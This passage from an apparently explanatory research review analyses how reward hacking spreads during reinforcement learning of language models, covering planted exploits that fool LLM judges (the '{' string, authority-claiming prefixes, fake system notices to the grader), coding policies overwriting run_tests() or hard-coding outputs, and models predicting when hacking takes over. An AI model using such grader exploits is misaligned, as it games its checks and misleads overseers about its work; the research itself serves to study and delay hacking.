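The near-inverse relation between onset and exposure in the 12 winning families corresponds to this fitted line for the onset step $t$:

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

It favors the $1/p$ law over the logarithmic one, but the comparison needs care because the threshold for onset is low, and a family that starts at 4% is already close to it.

Suppose the judge accepts a family 90% of the time, and the family starts at either 4% or 1.2% of rollouts. Its accepted share has to rise by five points, so it must reach 9.6% of rollouts in the first case and 6.8% in the second. Starting at 1.2% takes 1.9 times as long as starting at 4% under the replicator equation, 2.8 times as long under the square-root law and 4.4 times as long under the plain gradient. The fitted line gives 3.5. These illustrative calculations show that the replicator equation's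 logarithmic law makes time depend too weakly on starting rate, and that the fitted slope of −1.03 can't by itself distinguish between the other two laws. Adding the two families that reached onset second in their runs changes the slope to −0.88.

The setup gives an independent reason to expect delays to scale as $1/p$. The judge already accepts about a fifth of the policy's rollouts on hard problems, mostly correct solutions. These accepted rollouts keep the spread of rewards nearly constant, as a varying visible score would. The forest stories had no such second source of reward, which may be why their delays scaled closer to $1/\sqrt{p}$.

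Lyu and colleagues also compared the two explanations directly. They calculated a logarithmic growth time for each family, $\log(1/p)$ divided by the gap between its acceptance rate and that of the starting policy's outputs. Its rank correlation with the onset step is 0.73, against −0.84 for exposure. The stronger correlation for exposure points the same way, but with 14 onsets the difference is not large.

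Each family had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded rollouts before onset. Lyu and colleagues use this roughly fixed number to explain the slope, but it is weaker evidence against the logarithmic law than the timing is, because the replicator equation also predicts a nearly fixed number. Under that equation, a rarer exploit takes longer to rise but earns fewer rewards per step, so for a given selection coefficient, the total up to a five-point rise is nearly the same at any low starting rate. The total is also nearly independent of the starting rate under the plain gradient.

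The families that did not win provide a better clue. Most planted strings faded unless the judge accepted them, and those that were more common at the start lost more of their share early in training (the rank correlation between initial rate and growth was −0.33). Under the replicator equation, initial rate should not affect relative growth, but the plain gradient pushes a common unrewarded string down more often than a rare one. Part of the correlation may be an artifact, because the researchers added half a count to each family before taking logarithms, which hides some of the decline in the rarest families.

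### Two families at a time

The six runs with two planted families test the timing on new starting policies. The percentages in the table are the initial rate and the acceptance rate. Adversarial prefixes are claims of authority for the answer ("with my advanced algorithms"), answer explanations are assertions that some theorem proves it, and system-prompt mimicry is text written to look like an official notice to the grader.

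| Judge | Family with higher exposure | Rival | Predicted onset | Observed onset | Rival's onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Adversarial prefix (2.1%, 61%) | Answer explanation (0.6%, 90%) | 82 | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Adversarial prefix (2.2%, 61%) | Answer explanation (0.4%, 90%) | 81 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.5%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 62 | 40 | 50 |
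| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.6%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%) | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer explanation (1.4%, 90%) | System-prompt mimicry (1.9%, 30%) | 84 | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer explanation (1.6%, 90%) | System-prompt mimicry (2.0%, 30%) | 74 | 50 | none |

All six onsets fell inside the recorded 90% windows, which run from a bit more than half the predicted step to a bit less than double it. But all six came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. The winners needed about as many rewards as in the main runs, 378 to 670, but collected them faster. Their average reward rate was 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. A formula based only on the starting rate doesn't account for this acceleration.

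Lyu and colleagues don't say why growth was faster. One possible reason is that the fitted line comes from runs with 14 planted families, in which the other 13 took up probability and sometimes earned rewards that raised the group mean. With a single rival, the leading family faced less competition. If so, the constant of 281 depends partly on the number of competing families, and runs with four or eight planted families should show growth rates in between.

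The first row is also evidence against the replicator equation. Answer explanations started at about a quarter of the rate of adversarial prefixes but had a much higher acceptance rate. With ordinary rollouts accepted 20% of the time, the equation therefore predicts that explanations reach onset first. In the actual run, prefixes reached onset at step 60 and explanations disappeared from the outputs.

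### Why the first winner can lose

In three of the six runs, the rival also reached onset, with a lag of 10 steps in one run, 20 in another and 130 in the third, and by the end of training it had displaced the first winner. A model with one exploit arm cannot represent this replacement, because its only exploit rises, levels off and stays.

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group mean, so it reinforces a family on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other rollouts in its group. In the third row of the table, the mean acceptance rate starts at about 0.21. The rate for "{" is 0.48 higher, and the rate for "Thought process:" is 0.65 higher. Both families gain, but the policy samples "{" almost four times as often, so its logit rises nearly three times as fast under the plain gradient.

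Now suppose that "{" makes up 90% of rollouts and ordinary answers the rest. The mean has risen to 0.64, so a rollout with "{" is only 0.05 above it, while one with "Thought process:" is still 0.22 above it. "{" has lost most of its advantage by becoming common, and only a family with a higher acceptance rate can still gain much. A second family reached onset in six runs (two main runs, one run with a blocked family and the three above), and in all six the later family had the higher acceptance rate.

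A bandit with three or more arms predicts such a succession. *Multi-Reward Hacking* calculates the expected GRPO updates for a policy that starts with 45% probability on an action that is usually rewarded, 5% on one that is always rewarded and 50% on one that never is. The usually rewarded action becomes more likely first, then gives way to the always rewarded one. The models give a less clear prediction of how long this takes. Mei and Osband explain why the plain gradient can get stuck. As long as some worse behavior survives, that behavior keeps the mean reward below the leader's, and the leader keeps gaining at nearly full strength because the policy samples it nearly every time.

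Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give a condition for when the best of three arms is past this danger. Let the rewards be $r_1>r_2>r_3$. The best arm has passed its lowest point once its probability, divided by that of the worst arm, reaches

$$\frac{r_2-r_3}{2\,(r_1-r_2)}$$

In the earlier three-arm example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 4. For "Thought process:", "{" and ordinary answers, with rewards of 0.86, 0.69 and about 0.20, it is 1.4. Reaching it requires ordinary answers to become rare, and the first winner causes most of their decline. The lower threshold is also consistent with displacement taking tens of steps rather than the thousands of iterations in the example.

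The starting probabilities also matter. When Mei and colleagues swapped them for the two better arms, giving the best arm 5% and the second-best 1%, the policy converged quickly. The best arm never disappears in any of these calculations because they use exact expected updates, whereas a finite batch can miss a rare family for many steps in a row. Answer explanations earned more reward than prefixes in both of the first two runs in the table, but they came back in only one. The third and fourth runs had nearly identical initial rates, but displacement occurred after 10 steps in one and 130 in the other. Exposure cannot predict these later events, since the families that took over had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 at the start.

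### The comparison with clonal interference

Population geneticists call a similar process clonal interference. In organisms that reproduce without sex, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals can't be combined in one descendant through mating, so their lineages compete and one usually displaces the other. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski worked out in 1998 that when a population is larger or mutations are more frequent, any given helpful mutation is less likely to take over, and the ones that do tend to have larger advantages. Many others become common for a while and then disappear. The sequencing study *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* found that 63% of the mutations it identified in evolving populations declined after reaching a peak, and more than half of those were extinct by the end of the experiment.

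The comparison holds for the main mechanism. A type spreads only if its fitness is above the population average, so each successful type raises the average that it and the others must exceed. These exploit families also can't combine, because a response consisting only of "{" can't also consist only of "Thought process:". An exploit that dominates at step 60 may therefore be only the first of several to do so, just as a mutation can spread and then lose to a fitter lineage.

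The comparison with an evolving population fails in three places. In an evolving population, new mutations keep appearing, and a lineage can acquire more of them as it spreads. In the sequencing study, 91% of the mutations above a frequency of 10% shared a clone with at least one other. In the training run, all 14 exploit families were present from the start, and "{" gained only a larger share as it spread. Growth rates also differ. An established mutant follows the replicator equation, while rarity slows an exploit's growth under the plain gradient, so an early lead protects an inferior exploit for longer than it would protect an inferior clone. Finally, a lost mutation has to arise again, whereas an exploit family missing from the rollouts still has some probability of being sampled.

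### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 14 onsets in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation set in on the hard problems alone, and the reverse never happened. Exploitation stayed flat on easy problems even for some families with exposures of up to 9.4, almost five times the lowest exposure that led to onset on hard problems.

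The judges were no stricter on easy problems. They accepted 14.7% of exploits on both sets. The difference was in what the exploits had to compete with. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the rollouts in a group of eight, an accepted one gets the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

The factor 7/8 appears because this trainer uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the values about 6% lower than in the earlier GRPO examples. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of rollouts on hard problems and around 65% on easy ones. The formula gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.87 at 20% and 0.69 at 65%, so the advantage is about 2.7 times as large on a hard problem. Most of this difference comes from subtracting the mean. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.80 and 0.35, a ratio of 2.3.

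A factor of 2.7 would slow exploitation on easy problems but would not obviously prevent it at an exposure of 9.4. The rejected exploits matter more because they get negative advantages, so a family gains on average only if its acceptance rate exceeds $q$. The fine-tuned judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, which is far above the average for rollouts on hard problems and slightly below it on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues built a second score on this idea, multiplying the initial rate by $(a-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It ranked all the same winners first in the main and two-family runs, and it was better at identifying high-exposure families that stayed flat.

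*SimHack* explained its easy-to-hard ordering by the same competition with honest solutions. The hard and easy sets drew on different mixtures of problem sources, which remains a confound. Among problems from a single source, the judges' acceptance rates still differed by a similar amount, but nobody trained a policy on a single-source set.

### Blocking one family from the start

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run with the same judge and starting policy but added a rule that rejected one family from the first step onward. This simulates a judge with one flaw repaired before training. They chose cases in which exposure and acceptance rate gave different predictions of which family would win next.

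Two of the runs blocked the family with the highest acceptance rate, which was the judge's worst flaw on paper, but this didn't change which family won. The other two blocked the winner of the main run. With the fine-tuned judge, the family with the next-highest exposure then won, as predicted. The prediction failed with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where system-prompt mimicry had the next-highest exposure but stayed flat, and adversarial prefixes, third in exposure, won instead.

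Exposure failed because it counts the rewards a family collects and ignores its rejections. The judge accepted mimicry 30% of the time and the starting policy's rollouts 26% of the time, so an average mimicry rollout was barely better than its group. The second score, which subtracts the group's acceptance rate, correctly ranks mimicry low, but it didn't identify the winner either. It ranked answer explanations first and adversarial prefixes second. Those two families had exposures of 2.15 and 2.04, close enough for chance to determine which won. The acceptance rate alone identified none of the four winners.

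Blocking the winning family delayed the first onset by only 10 and 20 steps. When several well-rewarded families have similar exposures, removing one gives the next the advantage. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar shift when researchers block exploits mid-run.

### One small policy, planted exploits and 300 steps

All of these results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, tested on math problems with integer answers and exploits that the researchers planted. In the main runs, exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the two-family runs they replaced only 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to accidental contamination, but the policy still learned the strings by imitation before reinforcement learning began.

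At its natural rates, this policy's combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every exploit. If the fitted line holds at that exposure, onset would come after step 10,000. The unseeded runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, which is consistent with the line but is a weak test of it. Huang and colleagues' larger policy found "{" and gibberish unaided after about 450 iterations. Either that policy's natural rates were much higher or the line does not hold for exploits this rare, and it is impossible to tell which without a measurement of those rates.

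The 300-step limit matters most for succession. In one run, the second family reached onset at step 170, 130 steps after the first. If that delay had been three times as long, the run would have ended before the second family's onset. Most of the main runs with exploitation ended with the first winner still in place, but longer runs could have ended differently.

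## How exploits spread across prompts that share parameters

The forest-story runs used a single prompt. In the judge-model runs, exposure was the sum of rewarded exploits across all 32 prompts in a training step. That sum makes sense only if rewarding the exploit on one prompt also makes it more likely on the others. This can happen in a language model because every prompt uses the same weights, but modeling each prompt as a separate bandit leaves the effect out.

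### Two prompts and one shared number

Suppose an exploit earns the same reward on two prompts. Before training, the policy uses it in 5% of rollouts on the first prompt and 0.05% on the second. Under the plain softmax gradient, with the rate constant set to 1, the exploit's log-odds on each prompt rise at a rate of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability on that prompt. If each prompt has its own parameters, the exploit takes about 25 time units to reach half of rollouts on the first prompt and about 2,014 on the second, according to the two-arm delay formula.

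Now let both prompts depend on one shared number $b$, which starts at zero and is added to the log-odds of each:

$$L_1=\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}+b,\qquad L_2=\log\frac{0.0005}{0.9995}+b$$

The update adds the two prompts' gradients, so

$$\frac{db}{dt}=p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$$

The exploit now reaches one half after about 25 units on the first prompt and about 47 on the second. (All figures calculated from this example are illustrations, not measurements.) Sharing parameters barely speeds up the exploit's spread on the first prompt, because the second supplies only about 1% of the combined push at the start. The second prompt, however, receives a push about 95 times as strong as its own. The policy hardly ever samples the exploit there, but updates from the hack-prone first prompt raise its probability on the second as well.

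Sharing also makes the exploit's takeover look less abrupt on the second prompt. With separate parameters, the exploit takes 2,001 units to reach 10% there, 75 times as long as the 27 units it then takes to reach 90%. With a shared parameter, it takes 37 units to reach 10% and another 24 to reach 90%. Sharing also brings the two prompts' takeovers close together. Averaged over both prompts, the exploit's share passes one half after 36 units with sharing and after about 1,020 without it.

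The hack-prone prompt has a limited effect on the exploit's spread to the second prompt, because that effect shrinks as the exploit's probability on the hack-prone prompt approaches 100%. If the exploit started at a probability of one in a million on the second prompt, it would take about 400 units to reach one half. That is far less than the million units it would take if the second prompt were trained alone, but still much later than the exploit's takeover of the first prompt at 25 units. For very rare exploits, this delay grows roughly with the square root of the inverse of their starting probability.

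Under the replicator equation, full sharing with equal payoffs would change nothing. The combined gradient is proportional to $p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$, and the natural policy gradient divides it by the sensitivity of the outputs to $b$, which is the same sum. Both log-odds therefore rise at the same constant rate as they would without sharing. Sharing matters under the plain gradient because that gradient is slow when an exploit is rare.

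### Partial sharing, negative sharing and unequal payoffs

Real prompts share only some of what determines their behavior. Let $c$ be the fraction of each prompt's push that reaches the other, where $c=1$ is the shared number above and $c=0$ means separate parameters. The exploit reaches one half on the first prompt after about 25 units in every case, but its growth on the second prompt depends heavily on $c$.

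| Coupling $c$ | Time until one half on the 0.05% prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47 |
| 0.5 | about 120 |
| 0.1 | about 870 |
| 0 | 2,014 |
| −0.1 | about 5,700 |
| −0.5 | about 25 million |

Even a coupling of 0.1 more than halves the delay. If the coupling is negative, reinforcing the exploit on one prompt suppresses it on the other, and a modest negative coupling can delay the second takeover past the end of any real run.

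The last row corresponds to the bandit in *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which has two contexts that each reward a different arm. The policy has one private parameter per context and one bias shared by both. The contexts push this bias in opposite directions, which gives a coupling of −0.5. When one context is well ahead, its push on the bias outweighs the other context's whole gradient, and the second context gets worse until the first is nearly learned. Learning then stalls on a plateau. The plateaus largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues removed the shared bias. They also disappeared under supervised learning, in which a rare correct answer gets a full-strength push. Long plateaus therefore needed both negative coupling and a learning signal that shrinks when correct answers are rare.

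The example's other strong assumption is that the exploit gains the same reward on both prompts. Suppose instead that the grader is sound on the second prompt, and the exploit loses as much reward there as it gains on the first. With a single shared parameter, the updates from the two prompts cancel when the exploit's probability is 91% on the first prompt and 9% on the second. By then, training has raised its probability on the second prompt from 0.05% to 9%, even though the exploit reduces reward there.

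### The coupling in a real language model

In a neural network, the coupling comes from the gradients. Nguyen and colleagues derive the effect of one small update made with response $y$ to prompt $x$ on the log-probability of another response $y'$ to prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how similarly the probabilities of the two responses depend on the weights. If it is positive, rewarding one response makes the other more likely too. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole prompts. Two prompts interfere positively if the gradients of their success probabilities point in broadly the same direction, and negatively if they point in opposing directions.

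Measurements on mathematics problems show both positive and negative coupling. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem improved results in every subject area of a 500-problem test set. For some training problems, most of that gain may come from fixing the format of the model's answers, which carries over to any problem. The harm to other problems that Nguyen and colleagues reported is negative coupling, and it grew as training went on.

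Their experiments also show a style of answer spreading across prompts. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and reinforcement learning made it dominant. It also displaced code on a separate science benchmark, where code had been more accurate.

These results suggest that a generic exploit should spread across prompts more easily than the ability to solve problems correctly. Code that replaces a test function can be nearly the same for every programming problem, while each problem needs its own correct solution. The gradients of two such exploits should therefore be more alike than those of two correct solutions. Measuring the gradient dot products for both kinds of response would test this inference.

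A theory of honest learning describes the same fading push as the two-prompt example. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyze a one-layer transformer trained on problems that require a chain of $L$ steps, with reward only for the final answer. The push from problems of length $L$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^L\,(1-\Delta)$$

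where $\Delta$ is roughly the margin by which the model favors the right next step. Long problems contribute almost nothing while $\Delta$ is small, and short ones stop contributing as $\Delta$ approaches 1. If each length in the training mix is only a few times the previous one, longer problems start to contribute before the shorter ones stop. If the gaps are large, reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. Experiments with multiplication of numbers of different lengths showed the same two patterns. If exploits behave similarly, a training set whose prompts range smoothly from hack-prone to hack-resistant should show one steady spread, and a set with a wide gap should show a second, delayed takeover.

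### Options that share features

The options, or arms, within a single prompt can also share parameters. In a linear softmax policy, each arm $a$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi_a$, called its features, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\phi_a\cdot\theta}$. The probabilities of arms with similar features rise and fall together. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei et al., 2025) shows that the policy may then never converge to the best arm, even with exact updates and unlimited time.

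They compare two bandits, both with four arms worth 9, 8, 7 and 6.

| Reward | Features, first bandit | Features, second bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The two bandits differ only in that the second and third arms have swapped features. Gradient training reaches the best arm from every starting point in the first bandit, but in the second it can stay on the arm worth 8 forever. The two best arms in the second bandit lie in opposite directions, so the policy would have to pass through an arm worth 7 or 6 to move from one to the other, and following the gradient never lowers expected reward.

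For three arms ranked from best to worst, Lin and colleagues prove convergence under two conditions. Some weighting of the features must rank the arms in the order of their rewards, and the features must satisfy

$$(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)>0$$

In words, a change that favors the second-best arm over the worst must also favor the best arm over the worst. Separate arms always meet both conditions, so the bandit model's prediction that the highest-reward exploit eventually wins depends on treating exploits as separate. Initial rates and rewards alone can't show whether the prediction will hold, because the two four-armed bandits can start with the same ones.

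### 325 coding runs

The largest body of evidence on coupling comes from *SimHack*, in which Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva trained the small open-weight models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO. The data set has 325 runs covering 33 training recipes. A recipe is the combination of starting model, prompt order, number of rollouts per prompt, learning rate and similar settings.

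The runs contain two loopholes, never both at once. In the "overwrite" version, used in 305 runs, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own `run_tests()`, and the grader gives full reward if that function passes. In the "lazy" version, used in 20 runs, the grader gives full reward for passing the few examples printed in the prompt, so a program can hard-code the expected outputs.

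The researchers label each rollout as correct, hacking or other, and define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. In the overwrite version, a correct program still counts as a hack if it comes with a `run_tests()` that would accept bad solutions. In the lazy version, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every printed example and none of the hidden tests. A partly correct program that passes the examples earns full reward but is labeled "other", so onset in the lazy runs can come after half of the rollouts are already earning undeserved reward.

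The runs' short length is evidence against treating each problem as a separate bandit. A 4B run averaged about 190 steps. With 16 prompts per step and 992 problems, it would visit each problem about three times and sample about 48 rollouts for it. If the exploit started at 0.1% on a problem, those 48 rollouts would include it less than 5% of the time. Separate bandits could hardly produce a takeover, since most would never sample the exploit. An exploit that is rare on most problems can reach half of all rollouts only if reinforcement on some problems changes behavior on the others.

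### Why the initial rate was not enough

A higher initial rate meant an earlier onset in the keyword runs but sometimes a later one in the coding runs. Some of this may reflect differences in how often the starting models solve problems honestly, but coupling alone can reverse the order, because the average rate leaves out how the exploit is distributed over the prompts. In the earlier example of two prompts with one shared number, a policy that starts at 2% on both prompts reaches an average share of one half after about 28 units. A policy that starts at 5% on one and 0.05% on the other needs 36, even though its average initial rate is higher, at 2.5%.

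With the starting policy held fixed, onset also changed with the prompt order, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate. The bandit model accounts for the last two without any coupling between prompts. A higher learning rate shortens the delay in all three growth laws. More rollouts per prompt also made onset earlier, as the small-group calculation predicts. A lone exploit in a group of $G$ rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the average push toward it is $p\sqrt{G-1}$. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts should then roughly halve the number of steps to onset, although each step uses four times as many rollouts. The effect should be weaker when honest solutions also earn reward in the same group.

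The effect of prompt order is harder to explain with separate bandits. If prompts don't affect each other, reordering them changes when each bandit gets its updates but hardly changes what those updates do. However, these runs lower the learning rate over time, so early prompts get larger updates. The onset measure is also sensitive to order because it uses only the current step's rollouts, so the share of hacks can cross one half in a batch of hack-prone prompts even if hacking hasn't spread to other prompts.

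### A population model with coupling

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator to predict onset without doing the training run. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other behavior, without using a neural network. It estimates their starting values from rollouts of the untrained policy. Each simulated step has three parts.

1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step and draws a random number of correct, hacking and other rollouts for each, according to the current probabilities.
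2. It scores these rollouts against the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities on all prompts, including those not in the batch.

The third step contains the coupling. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change since the start of training in prompt $i$'s log-odds of hacking, measured against "other" behavior. Without a smoothing term that resembles momentum, the update is

$$\Delta_i\leftarrow(1+\eta A_i)\,\Delta_i+\eta\,b_i$$

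The additive term $b_i$ raises or lowers the log-odds directly. The multiplicative term $A_i$ makes earlier changes grow or shrink. A negative $A_i$ pulls the model's behavior on the prompt back toward where it started, much like a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The update for correct behavior has the same form.

Both terms depend on what happened on the other prompts in the batch. Each combination of prompt and behavior has a sender vector $u$ and a receiver vector $v$, which are short lists of fitted numbers. For a batch of $m$ prompts, the additive term is

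$$b_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} a_{jk}\;(v_i\cdot u_{jk})$$

where $a_{jk}$ is the average reinforcement that behavior $k$ received on prompt $j$, and $k$ is either correct or hacking. The dot product says how strongly reinforcing that behavior on prompt $j$ affects hacking on prompt $i$. The vectors keep the model small. With 992 prompts and two behaviors, a full table of influences would have about 3.9 million entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few runs.

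The bandit and population models are special cases of the fitted simulator. If the multiplicative term is zero and each prompt responds only to its own hacking, every prompt is a separate population, and $b_i$ acts as the selection coefficient for hacking. If groups are also large and only the exploit earns reward, the average reinforcement is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the GRPO growth law. If instead all the dot products for hacking are equal, every prompt's log-odds move together, as in the example with one shared number. The simulator can also represent anything between these extremes, as well as negative coupling and competition from correct solutions.

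In the gradient formula, the influence of one response on another is the dot product of their gradients, so it is the same in both directions. The simulator instead uses separate sender and receiver vectors, so a prompt can influence others strongly without responding much to them. Adam and other details of training could produce some asymmetry, but a large asymmetry in the fitted vectors would suggest that they also reflect something other than shared gradients.

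### How well the predictions matched

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same random prompt order and other settings. They then used it to predict eight recipes for the 4B model. They had also trained ten real runs per recipe, which they repeatedly split into two groups of five, using one group as the truth and the other as a prediction to compare with the simulator's. The table gives the average relative error in the median onset step.

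| 4B recipe | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

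The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed order, against 0.67 for the five real runs.

The simulator's prediction beats one made from five real training runs, but the comparison favors the simulator. If one group of five contains the later onsets, the other contains the earlier ones, so the two medians always fall on opposite sides of the middle of all ten. A prediction equal to the median of all ten runs would therefore have only about half the error of the five-run prediction, or about 12%, which is close to the simulator's 11.3%. With only ten runs per recipe, there is so much noise that a better predictor would be hard to detect.

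Runs that never reach 50% hacking count as having their onset at the last step, so the zero errors for both methods in the first row suggest that hacking never became dominant at the lower learning rate, and that the simulator predicted this. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator has almost no advantage in predicting early onsets. Its loss when predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset is 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs. Someone who wants to stop training safely before hacking takes over needs that early estimate more than the median.

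The right-hand column also shows how much onset varies between runs of one recipe. Onset in two groups of five runs differed by 45% when hack-prone prompts came last and by 9% when easy prompts came first. Putting hack-prone prompts last should make onset depend more on a few chance discoveries early in the run, and with coupling it also depends on which prompts those discoveries happen on. The effect of rollout count fits this account less well. More rollouts should reduce the role of chance, but onset varied more with 32 rollouts per prompt than in either random order with 16.

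### Curricula and the prompts that spread hacking

Simulated runs take almost no compute, so the researchers used them to choose a curriculum, the order in which to present the prompts. They designed several orderings by hand and trained with the four that looked most promising in simulation. With these four, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings: random, easy first, hack-prone first and hack-prone last. Across all eight orderings, predicted and observed onset had a rank correlation of 0.79.

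Before onset, the selected curricula also had a 4.7% higher rate of honest correct solutions, in relative terms. Some of that gain may reflect the longer training that a later onset allows. The simulator's contribution to the delay is also unclear, because the designers already intended these orderings to delay hacking. Training with some of the orderings that the simulator rejected would separate its contribution from the designers'.

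Practitioners often present easy prompts first because this helps honest learning. Coupling may be another reason this order made hacking start earlier, besides the shortage of honest solutions competing with exploits on the late, difficult prompts. Any tendency to exploit that the policy learns on the easy prompts is already in the shared weights when it reaches the difficult ones.

The fitted vectors also rank the prompts by how strongly they spread hacking. The top prompt is a grid-coloring problem, for which the model wrote a program that returned the right numbers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. The next two are a problem about minimum steps, where the program returned its input almost unchanged, and one about joining strings, where it only reversed them. In the lazy version, ordinary wrong programs that happen to pass the examples are fairly common at first and plain hard-coding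 is much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominates, so a prediction based on initial counts would have been wrong.

The ranking comes from a fitted model and doesn't establish that the top-ranked prompts cause hacking to spread. A prompt could rank high because its hacks tended to appear just before hacking rose everywhere for some other reason. One way to test for causation is to train once without the top-ranked prompts and once without low-ranked prompts that are equally prone to hacking, then compare how much hacking spreads in each run.

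### What the fitted coupling can and cannot replace

The simulator's accuracy suggests that the population model fails on mixed prompts mainly because it omits coupling, and that adding coupling can correct much of the error. The simulator predicted the median onset without modeling the network's billions of weights. The coupling fitted on a 0.6B model also worked for a model about seven times as large, so coupling seems to depend more on the prompts and the loophole than on model size, at least within one model family.

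A simulator fitted with no influence between prompts would show how much of the accuracy comes from coupling rather than from random sampling or competition with correct solutions. It is also unclear whether the coupling stays constant. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates affected unrelated problems more strongly as training went on, but the sender and receiver vectors are fixed for the whole run. The multiplicative term may partly compensate, because it lets a batch's effect grow with the change that has already taken place.

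The repair also loses much of the simple models' appeal. They predict a delay from an initial rate and a reward gap, whereas the simulator needs data from runs in which hacking has already spread. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one 4B run, so the simulator has to replace about three such runs before it saves compute. Estimating the starting probabilities takes further sampling. The researchers sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of the 992 overwrite problems, about a million in total, which equals the output of twenty average training runs. Even with that many rollouts, a problem with no hack in its sample could have a true rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, and the simulator assigns it a small positive value.

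The fitted vectors are specific to particular prompts in a particular environment, and a new prompt has none. The simulator can therefore reorder or reselect the fitted prompts, but it can't predict the effect of adding new ones. The researchers also fitted the overwrite and lazy loopholes separately, so their results don't show whether learning one kind of exploit makes another more likely.

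## When hacking spreads from one kind of exploit to another

A policy that learns a loophole on one prompt can use it on others, because the same weights handle all of them. Rewarding one loophole may also make the policy exploit different ones, depending on what the update reinforces. The update could reinforce a specific trick, such as replacing a test function, or a whole family of exploits, such as every way of tampering with tests. It could also reinforce a general tendency to look for flaws in the grader and use any it finds. Biologists have a similar debate, about the "unit of selection", over whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups.

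The predicted delay depends on whether selection acts on single tricks or on a general tendency to exploit, because a general tendency is rewarded on every loophole at once. Suppose there are 13 loopholes, each present on one thirteenth of the training prompts, and the policy starts out exploiting each of them in 0.1% of the rollouts where it is present. Under the plain gradient, a general tendency takes about 1,013 time units to reach one half, the same as an exploit that works on every prompt. Four related tricks that rise together need about 3,300 units. A single trick rising alone needs about 13,200, because it is reinforced on only one prompt in 13. A general tendency could therefore start 13 times rarer than the single tricks and take over at about the same time. Under the replicator equation, all of these cases take equally long, for the same reason that sharing parameters between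 prompts made no difference there.

If a model learns separate tricks with different initial rates, total hacking should climb in stages as one trick after another takes over, whereas a general tendency to hack should produce a single steep rise. A general tendency also raises exploitation of loopholes that never occurred in training, so experiments on this question usually train on some kinds of exploit and test on others.

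### A takeover that did not arrive

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each type has its own defective grader, and a secure grader checks whether the program really works. The easiest exploits need only a particular string in a comment. In one harder exploit, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

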